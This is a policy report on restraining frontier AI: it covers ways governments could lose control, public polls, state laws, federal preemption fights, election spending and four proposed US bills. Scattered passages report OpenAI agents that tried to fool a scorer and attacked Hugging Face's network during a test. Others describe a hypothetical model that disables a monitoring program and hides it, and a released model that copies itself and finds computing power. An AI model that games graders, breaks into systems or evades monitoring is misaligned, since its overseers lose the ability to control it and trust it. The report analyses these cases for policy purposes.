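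Legislators who have passed binding laws, but do not think them sufficient, have also joined this shift. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to coordinate on pacing, which they called "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe.

### How governments could lose the ability to act

Governments could also decide to restrain AI only after they have lost the ability to do so. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by Peter Barnett of MIRI, examines what might cause this. It starts from a plan in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. They would also restrict research that could make the ban ineffective, and check that other states were doing the same.

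Under this plan, people could keep using existing models. Barnett focuses on training because it is much easier to police. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it afterwards. He describes fifteen ways governments could lose control.

| Pathway | How it would weaken control | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips: hidden stock | Smugglers, stockpiling states and armies keep chips out of inspectors' sight | With difficulty |
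| Chips: untracked production | More factories and countries learn to make AI chips | With difficulty |
| Chips: failed monitoring | Operators fool the monitors, or rivals stop trusting them | Yes |
| Training: scattered runs | Many small, permitted sites train one model together | With difficulty |
| Training: better algorithms | Developers need less computing power for the same capability | Almost impossible |
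| Training: new methods | A new design needs far fewer chips, or a model becomes dangerous when it runs for longer | Almost impossible |
| Training: failed research limits | Scientists move abroad or join secret programmes | With difficulty |
| Models: development | Nobody can prove to a rival that every copy of a dangerous model is gone | Almost impossible |
| Models: release | Anyone with a few chips can run the model | Almost impossible |
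| Models: autonomy | A released model copies itself and finds its own computing power | Almost impossible |
| Politics: dependence | Businesses, armies and the public come to rely on AI and its progress | With difficulty |
| Politics: company influence | Developers lobby against restraint, perhaps with AI-made propaganda | Yes |
| Politics: refused inspections | Rival states won't open sensitive sites | Yes |
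| Politics: weak deterrence | Leaders won't punish violations | Yes |
| Politics: geopolitical change | War, or the spread of AI to more powers, puts a US–China deal out of reach or makes it inadequate | With difficulty |

A rule could quickly lose its effect as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in a little over six years. At the faster rate, that would happen in less than two. An inspector can find a data centre with 100,000 chips far more easily than a room with 100.

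Three of the four pathways that Barnett thinks governments could reverse are political, while all five that he thinks almost impossible to reverse are technical. This is an argument against waiting for a friendlier president, because even if an election replaces an administration that refuses limits, the new one cannot recall a published model or make researchers forget an algorithm.

Barnett's near-term proposals are milder than his full plan. Governments would require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, and keep chipmaking in a few places. They would also pay for monitoring that can withstand attacks by states, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and share information with rivals. None of this would halt AI development, and he expects the costs to be fairly small.

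Barnett gives no probabilities for the pathways, and he admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. He concludes that governments should act early, but for the same reason they can't be sure they still have time. His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is also very broad, because it includes any model that can substantially help to develop a more harmful one. He assumes that no existing model qualifies, but METR's finding that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's own research makes that assumption harder to rely on.

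### What do the polls measure?

Americans broadly support slower development. In a September poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Trump gives competition with China as his reason for refusing a slowdown, but slightly fewer than half of adults rated it as highly important.

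CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* cites a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

These answers don't show how much voters care. Someone can say AI is developing too fast and still vote based on food prices. AP-NORC's respondents could call every goal important, so their answers don't show which ones they would give up. NBC's exit poll is better evidence of strong feeling, because most voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But that question combines training limits with local disputes over power and land.

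The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October poll that Ipsos ran on its KnowledgePanel for ABC News and the Washington Post. In the poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and only 33% a high risk of human extinction. About two-thirds opposed building new data centres. A politician could satisfy much of this public with help for workers and limits on construction, without restricting the training of frontier models. Campaigners for binding limits have a sympathetic public, but they can't yet show that many votes depend on their demand.

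### Can a failed campaign do harm?

Some people in AI safety feared that pushing for limits would fail and make enemies. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected AI researchers to see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". She replied that most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, so asking them for caution is hardly a betrayal. The Pacing the Frontier letter supports her view. The 2023 pause campaign failed, but three years later many of the researchers it might have alienated signed the letter, which requests the means to slow down.

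The earlier failure may still have done some damage. Mowshowitz thinks the letter attracted so many signatures partly because it used the word "pacing" instead of older terms such as "pause" and "shutdown". Developers have also trained many models far stronger than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, so anyone who predicted disaster from the next generation has lost some credibility. Campaigners who say in advance which danger signs would justify a limit are less likely to lose credibility this way than those who predict a date.

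### Would a pause lead to a sudden jump?

Chips and ideas can accumulate during a pause. Suppose developers stop large training runs for two years. Each year, the stock of chips doubles and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds. The first run after the pause could then be equivalent to one 36 times as large as the last run before it. Without a pause, researchers would have had several intermediate models to learn from.

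This objection is strongest against a pause that covers only training. For example, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's latest delay, which postpones the main stage of training by six weeks while research continues, would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Barnett's plan addresses this by also tracking chips and restricting research on better algorithms. A regulator could then raise the training limit in small steps, which would bring back the intermediate models. But restricting research is harder to verify and much more intrusive than stopping a few large training runs.

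Grace mentions a related worry that if the world can slow down only for a limited time, it may do better to save that time until models are advanced enough to be worth studying. This fits Amodei's view of 2023, but it is a weaker argument against slowing in 2026, when he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

### Would limits concentrate power or exempt armies?

The kind of restraint Barnett describes would put more of the world's chips in large, monitored data centres and leave fewer for small buyers, which would benefit the biggest cloud companies. Critics of the Pacing the Frontier letter suspected its corporate supporters of wanting rules that keep out competitors, a form of regulatory capture. A government that licenses AI could also reserve the strongest models for its own use.

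Military exemptions are a particular danger. Barnett expects states to resist tracking chips in sensitive military data centres, and some may stockpile chips before a ban begins. A law that stopped companies but not armies could leave the most capable models with armies, which have the most reason to use them in secret. Rival states would also have little reason to trust the ban. Advocates therefore need a limit on training to cover government projects, which makes the limit harder to pass.

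But governments can concentrate power without new laws. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was already deciding, with little explanation, which frontier models customers could have. A statute could set conditions for such decisions and let courts review them. It could also make matters worse if Congress wrote the same discretion into law, so the objection is a reason to read each bill closely.

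### Is resilience a better goal?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out another approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform.

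The Hugging Face incident partly supports the case for building defences. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. Good defences protect against criminals and foreign states as well as runaway agents, and a country can build them without anyone else's agreement.

Resilience and limits can also support each other. The delay of Claude Mythos gave selected firms time to repair their software, and Altman has said that developers may need to slow down to give society time "to harden" against new capabilities. They conflict when they compete for money and political attention, or when one of them can't work. If institutions already slow the effects of AI, a cap on training adds little safety for the burden it imposes. If a released model could copy itself and find its own computing power, as in Barnett's autonomy pathway,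 repairs afterward might come too late. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence. Someone who thinks it probably will has much more reason to press for a limit on training.

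## What has worked against industry and White House opposition?

Between 2024 and 2026, advocates of binding limits won two state laws on frontier AI, lost a stronger bill to a veto, and helped stop Congress from suspending state AI laws. Much of the technology industry opposed them each time, and the White House did too from 2025.

| Campaign | What advocates wanted | Main opponents | What they gave up | Result |
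|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Safety duties, yearly audits and a way to shut models down | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the state's chamber of commerce | A new agency, and penalties for carelessness before any harm | Veto, September 2024 |
| US Senate, moratorium on state AI laws | Freedom for states to regulate | The White House, technology companies, Senator Ted Cruz | Nothing in the end | Removal by 99 votes to 1, July 2025 |
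| California, SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports and later audits | Technology and business groups | The audits and nine-tenths of the maximum fine | Law, September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety plans, incident reports and a ban on releasing dangerous models | Technology investors and trade groups | The ban and nine-tenths of the maximum fine | Law, December 2025 |

### A veto in California, then a law

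State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, follow a written safety plan and pay for an outside audit every year. They would also have needed a way to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

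Wiener weakened SB 1047 in the legislature. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that he replaced a planned state agency with a nine-member board. He also gave up the state's power to seek penalties for careless practices that had not yet hurt anyone. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. So did CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, which said the bill would have stifled innovation.

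Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said that a state law might well be justified while Congress did nothing. His main objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He wanted rules based on evidence about what models can do and where people use them.

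Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025, and Wiener used them for SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the new bill "very light-touch" and listed what he had cut to reduce opposition. The cuts included:

- independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- a maximum fine of $10 million, which fell to $1 million;
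- the full set of duties for developers with yearly revenue between $100 million and $500 million;
- public disclosure of the risks from models that companies use internally;
- whistleblower protection for contractors.

Anthropic supported SB 53. The Senate approved the final text 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessment of the catastrophic risks. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within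 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. But the law sets no safety standard that models must meet, and a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the narrower definitions matter. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical incident, three of which require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tried to fool a scorer and attacked the company's own network, so the fourth category may apply, but a company that wanted to stay silent could argue that it doesn't.

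Like SB 1047, SB 53 targets the largest models, the feature Newsom had criticised most in the earlier bill. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a test of company revenue. But SB 53 required less than SB 1047, followed the experts' report and had Anthropic's support. Because these changes came together, nobody can tell which of them persuaded Newsom to sign.

### New York's RAISE Act

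In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat. The bill would have barred large developers from releasing frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53 by dropping the ban and cutting the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

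The remaining provisions are stricter than California's law in two ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The duties begin on 1 January 2027. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* calls the law "a relatively strong AI transparency bill". That is a fair description of its transparency rules, but neither state's law lets a regulator forbid a training run.

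A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The laws probably get most of their force from publicity, whistleblowers and the legal trouble that follows a false statement.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress could cancel all of this through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz turned it into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to preserve her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium.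 On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the moratorium, as had child-safety groups and Amodei. Many of them cared about states' rights, children or musicians and had little interest in catastrophic risk. Opposition was also weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to fail. Still, the alliance held later that year, when Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill and dropped the idea.

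Trump then acted alone, and on 11 December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome, and threatened to withhold broadband funds from the states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order depended on court rulings, the funding threat and a later act of Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and SB 53 took effect on schedule. The order may have discouraged legislators in poorer states, but that is much harder to observe.

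The White House has also opposed federal limits. In Executive Order 14409, Trump ruled out mandatory licensing before a model's release but included some measures against national security risks, according to The Standard. When current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears in September 2026, members of both parties pushed for votes on AI bills. Trump replied in a post on 14 September that AI taking over the world was a hoax. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and promised that nobody would stop AI during his term. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House accord with the companies. The pressure may have helped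 bring about the pledges in that accord, but it did not lead to a law.

### What both sides spent

Companies lobby Congress every year, whether or not there is an election. In 2024 Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying on all subjects, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. These totals don't separate spending for regulation from spending against it, and a company may do both.

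Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them took opposite sides on AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override the states'. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stricter rules, and Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions more to a related non-profit on the condition that none of it goes to elections.

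Supporters of regulation were not outspent in these campaigns. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money, counts a lower total of $79 million from all AI super PACs, but she includes only races for Congress.

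### The Bores primary

More than a quarter of that $79 million went to the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8 million to defeat Bores, whose RAISE Act had made him its chief target. Transformer counts more than $19 million that pro-safety super PACs spent supporting him. His main rival, Micah Lasher, had at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the outside money on each side was roughly equal. With most votes counted, Lasher led 39% to 35%.

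The evidence that the industry made an example of Bores is poor. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an April poll and by at most four in polls from May. The attacks brought him national attention and helped attract money to support him. They may also have lost him votes, and nobody can know how he would have done without either network. Lasher started as the favourite, with endorsements from Hochul and the retiring congressman. He also promised action on AI, and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either side's AI companies.

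Leading the Future lost some support after its victory. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Political pressure seems to have changed how the industry spent its money, even though Bores lost.

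### Win rates and the November results

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom at least 41 won. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These figures are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. A group that backed 38 certain winners and 10 candidates with even chances would expect 43 victories even if its support changed no votes. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports the same pattern for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

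Ohio offers a rare comparison because the same candidate faced the same industry twice. Cryptocurrency groups spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and he lost with 46.4% of the vote. Fairshake took credit for his defeat. In 2026 they spent $64 million against him and he won with about 49.7%, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms*. The extra money may have worked less well, but it is more plausible that other forces mattered more than the spending in both races.

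Those forces also make it hard to claim that AI decided the midterms. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters in those races had mainly been judging candidates on AI, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. The losses in both groups look more like a vote against the Republican Party.

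The best-known case is South Carolina, where super PACs close to Leading the Future supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. They spent $4.8 million according to Stan, or nearly $4.1 million according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The Democrat Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The attack may have helped, but Democrats also won Senate seats that night in Texas, Iowa and Kansas. Crediting AI with the result would require evidence that Graham lost more ground than Republicans in similar states where AI money played no part.

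Local ballot measures are a better test of opinion because voters answered a single question. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 such measures, according to Stan. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler quote a Republican technology lobbyist who thought AI and data centres were certainly a factor in her party's losses. But, as with the polls, opposition to data centres does not necessarily mean support for limits on training.

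Public First helped elect two experienced legislators to Congress, Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Some of the candidates Leading the Future backed have also turned out to favour regulation. The group spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

Passing a federal law will still be hard. CryptoPotato gives early estimates of 258 Democratic seats in the House and at least 54 in the Senate. With 54 senators, Democrats would need six Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 13 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives. These thresholds make Leading the Future's safe-seat donations easier to understand, since a group that only wants to block a bill needs only 41 senators or the president.

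### A lawsuit to stop development

Campaigners have also sought limits through the courts instead of Congress. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models.

Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. California's main statute forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" practice and lets judges order a company to stop. Courts can find conduct "unfair" even if no other law prohibits it, often by weighing its harm against its benefits. This makes the statute attractive to campaigners who have no AI law to enforce.

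Private plaintiffs must show that the practice cost them money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by diverting staff time to fight the practice, which may help the non-profits. The plaintiffs would then have to persuade a judge that a future danger outweighs large present benefits, when experts disagree about the danger and the companies say they can manage it. An executive's warning is evidence that the company knew of a risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. California courts may also decline such cases if deciding them would mean setting complex economic policy.

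A judge could more easily justify a narrower order, such as a ban on training without particular safeguards, than a halt. The suit might also make internal documents public if it gets far enough. It is too new to count as evidence for or against litigation.

### Keeping a law after winning it

In 2024, the European Union passed the AI Act, the most ambitious AI law of any large jurisdiction. It sets strict duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff or banks use to judge borrowers. Most of these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. The amendment also delayed duties for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices by a year, to August 2028.

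European companies had lobbied for a delay, and the European Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Both probably mattered. Leaving a law's details to later standards gives opponents another chance to weaken it and a legitimate reason to ask for more time. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, partly because it requires companies to describe their own methods. Advocates who want stricter duties may have to accept that opponents will have more time to attack those duties.

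The amendment that weakened the Act also banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban began on 2 December 2026. The postponed duties concern how organisations use AI more than how developers train frontier models, which the Act covers in separate rules.

An executive order is easier to undo than a law. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Some advocates think the order did lasting harm by making AI safety look like a Democratic cause. Others say Republican opposition was mild and reversible, and the 99–1 vote six months later fits their view better.

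### Should funders pay for more advocacy?

Critics complained in 2025 that AI safety funders spend too much on research and too little on advocacy. They cited an estimate that three people were researching US AI governance for each one advocating for it, a ratio they would reverse. They argue that researchers already understand the central problem, which is companies' incentive to release models too early. In their view, changing that incentive takes political work, and each year of further study leaves less time for it. They also argue that legislators can require a developer to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator without knowing when superintelligence will arrive.

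The history of SB 53 only partly supports this. In his veto message on Wiener's first bill, Newsom asked for better evidence, and he signed SB 53 only after experts had supplied a report. But the experts wrote that report because the first bill had forced Newsom to respond. Research and advocacy each seem to have made the other more useful.

The estimate also predates Public First's $63 million. The roughly $15 million it spent on Bores would have paid 75 policy staff $200,000 each for a year. Neither a ratio of researchers to advocates nor one lost primary shows whether hiring those staff would have been a better use of the money.

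### Which tactics have a record?

Advocates have done best when they only had to keep Congress from acting. In 2025, they twice blocked federal preemption of state AI laws with allies who disagreed about almost everything else. Those wins are a good reason to build alliances around states' rights and child safety, but they are weaker evidence that the same allies would vote for limits on AI training.

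Returning with a smaller bill also worked in California, and New York then adopted much of the result. The two cases are related, both states had Democratic governors and legislatures, and in both, advocates gave up the provisions that developers would have found hardest to accept. The record therefore supports pressing for disclosure laws after a defeat. It includes no American case in which advocates overcame industry opposition to win a power to stop training, so it offers no basis for estimating how often that demand succeeds.

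Election spending has produced the fewest clear results for its cost. The safety networks helped elect some allies to Congress, but in no race can the effect of their money be separated from other factors, and they spent the most on a candidate who lost. The backlash against Leading the Future is better documented, since donors withdrew and said so. Advocates may gain more from publicising the industry's spending than from trying to match it.

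## What would the proposed US laws compel?

California and New York require developers to describe their precautions, but neither state's laws let officials stop a training run. Members of Congress have introduced four bills that would give the federal government more power than these laws provide. The bills differ so much in scope that training the same model could be a crime under one and unregulated under another.

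### Four bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It places more duties on larger companies. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer that has spent $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The largest companies, with $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, must hire a government-licensed assessor. The assessor can see unredacted records and reports to the government at least every six months on whether the company's precautions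 are adequate.

Precautions are adequate under this bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets no limit on the risk itself, so a developer that expects its AI to cure major diseases could defend accepting a considerable chance of disaster. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that a risk of 10%, 1% or even 0.1% would not be "remotely acceptable", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, so assessors need not consider what the armed forces might lawfully do with a model.

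The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, focuses more on models already in use. Large AI companies would have to maintain the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps. The bill does not mention a power to stop training. Lieu points to 12 June, when the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. He argues that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that gave them no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

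Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, is the most severe of the proposed laws. It would impose a pause during which companies could not train, modify or fine-tune any advanced system, or release one they had already built, according to The Standard. The pause would end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, Scripps News reports, a developer would need a federal charter to operate and federal approval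 for each release. The bill would also ban recursive self-improvement, which Casar calls "AI building AI".

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | H.R. 9925 | H.R. 9917 | S. 2938 | H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for big companies | Over $100 million of computing power and at least $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 10^26 operations | At least 10^25 operations for the pause; superhuman or world-threatening ability for the ban |
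| Main enforcer | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | Department of Homeland Security | Energy Department | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Strongest power | Suspend development, release or internal use | Shut down a running model | Bar release without testing | Forbid training and destroy the technology |
| Heaviest penalty | $10 million a day, or 10 years in prison | $20 million a day | At least $1 million a day | 20 years in prison, and loss of the company's charter |
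| Effect on state law | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | No general override | No general override | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Introduced | July 2026 | July 2026 | September 2025 | September 2026 |

None of the four had become law by early December 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and both versions of the ban also went to committee. Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. By Lau and colleagues' later count, Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, so they will need four Republicans, not six, to pass most bills. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a single panel on AI because it would take AI away from their committees.

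### One model under three of the bills

Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, using $120 million of computing power. Before release, the company's safety staff run a test designed to provoke deception. The model disables a monitoring program and hides what it has done.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would not have to tell anyone, because the model falls below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The commerce secretary could not stop the work either. If the company had used 2 × 10^26 operations, the bill would cover the model, but the 72-hour reporting duty would still not apply to this result, because the bill's definition of an incident excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

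The company's licensed assessor could still find the result in the test records. If the assessor judged the risk catastrophic and imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then order the company to stop developing or using the model immediately. If the result only overturned an earlier favourable assessment, the assessor would have seven days to notify the government. In any other case, officials might not learn of the result until the next regular report, up to six months later.

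The AI Kill Switch Act would cover the smaller model, since it exceeds the bill's cost and revenue thresholds. But the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the company would have nothing to report and Homeland Security would have no grounds for an order. If the model did the same thing in everyday use, the company would have 15 days to report it. The department could then order a shutdown, and the company would have to obey while it appealed.

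Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the company would have broken the law by starting the training run if the pause was still in force. After the pause, regulators would have full access to the company's systems, staff and facilities, and could learn of the test directly. The bill forbids models that try to escape human oversight, and the department could refuse to approve this one. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no deadline for reporting or deciding, so the speed of any response would depend on how closely inspectors were watching.

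There is a good reason to exempt tests. Developers deliberately push models to misbehave in them, and would have a reason to test less if any bad result could lead to a shutdown. But a test is also the safest place to discover that a model can evade oversight. Congress could ask developers to report serious test results in confidence, without an automatic penalty, so that officials would be warned and companies would not suffer for testing.

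The wording would also matter if something like the Hugging Face break-in happened again. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test when they attacked, so the company could have claimed the AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for red-teaming. A regulator could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not one. The FRONTIER Act is clearer because it lists loss of control over a model as an incident and makes no exception for tests.

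Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer "deploys" a model only when it gives access to someone outside the company, according to the text on congress.wiki. A company could therefore keep using a dangerous model internally without ever submitting it for testing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* calls the bill a great first step but criticises this gap, since a superintelligence could threaten people before its developer releases it.

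### What a broad coalition asked for

On 16 September, twenty organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate with their minimum demands for a federal law. Groups as different as Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute signed the letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), as did Alex Bores and MIRI's Malo Bourgon.

The coalition wants the government, not the companies, to set mandatory safety standards. It also wants independent evaluation of models before companies release them or use them internally, and a federal law that leaves states free to require more. It does not ask for a pause, a ban or a speed limit, although some signatories want those too.

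The FRONTIER Act meets these demands only in part. The government would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the assessors, but each company would still write its own framework. The bill has no fine for a company that ignores an assessor's recommendation, though later regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Assessments would follow a schedule, so a company could release a new model between them. The bill would also override state laws, a step the coalition specifically opposes.

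The AI Kill Switch Act would not override state laws, but it would not require independent evaluation either. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the government itself test models, but only those a company plans to release. Of the four bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest towards government standards and inspection, well beyond what the coalition called its minimum.

### Anthropic's leaked draft and Amodei's principles

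On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. No member of Congress is known to have introduced the draft.

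Six weeks later, Amodei published an outline for legislation with five principles:

1. Risk assessments, including for models that a company only uses internally.
2. Testing and auditing by government agencies or licensed private testers.
3. Embedded evaluators inside the companies.
4. Speed limits, to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Pacing, which would let regulators hold back training when capability outruns safety.

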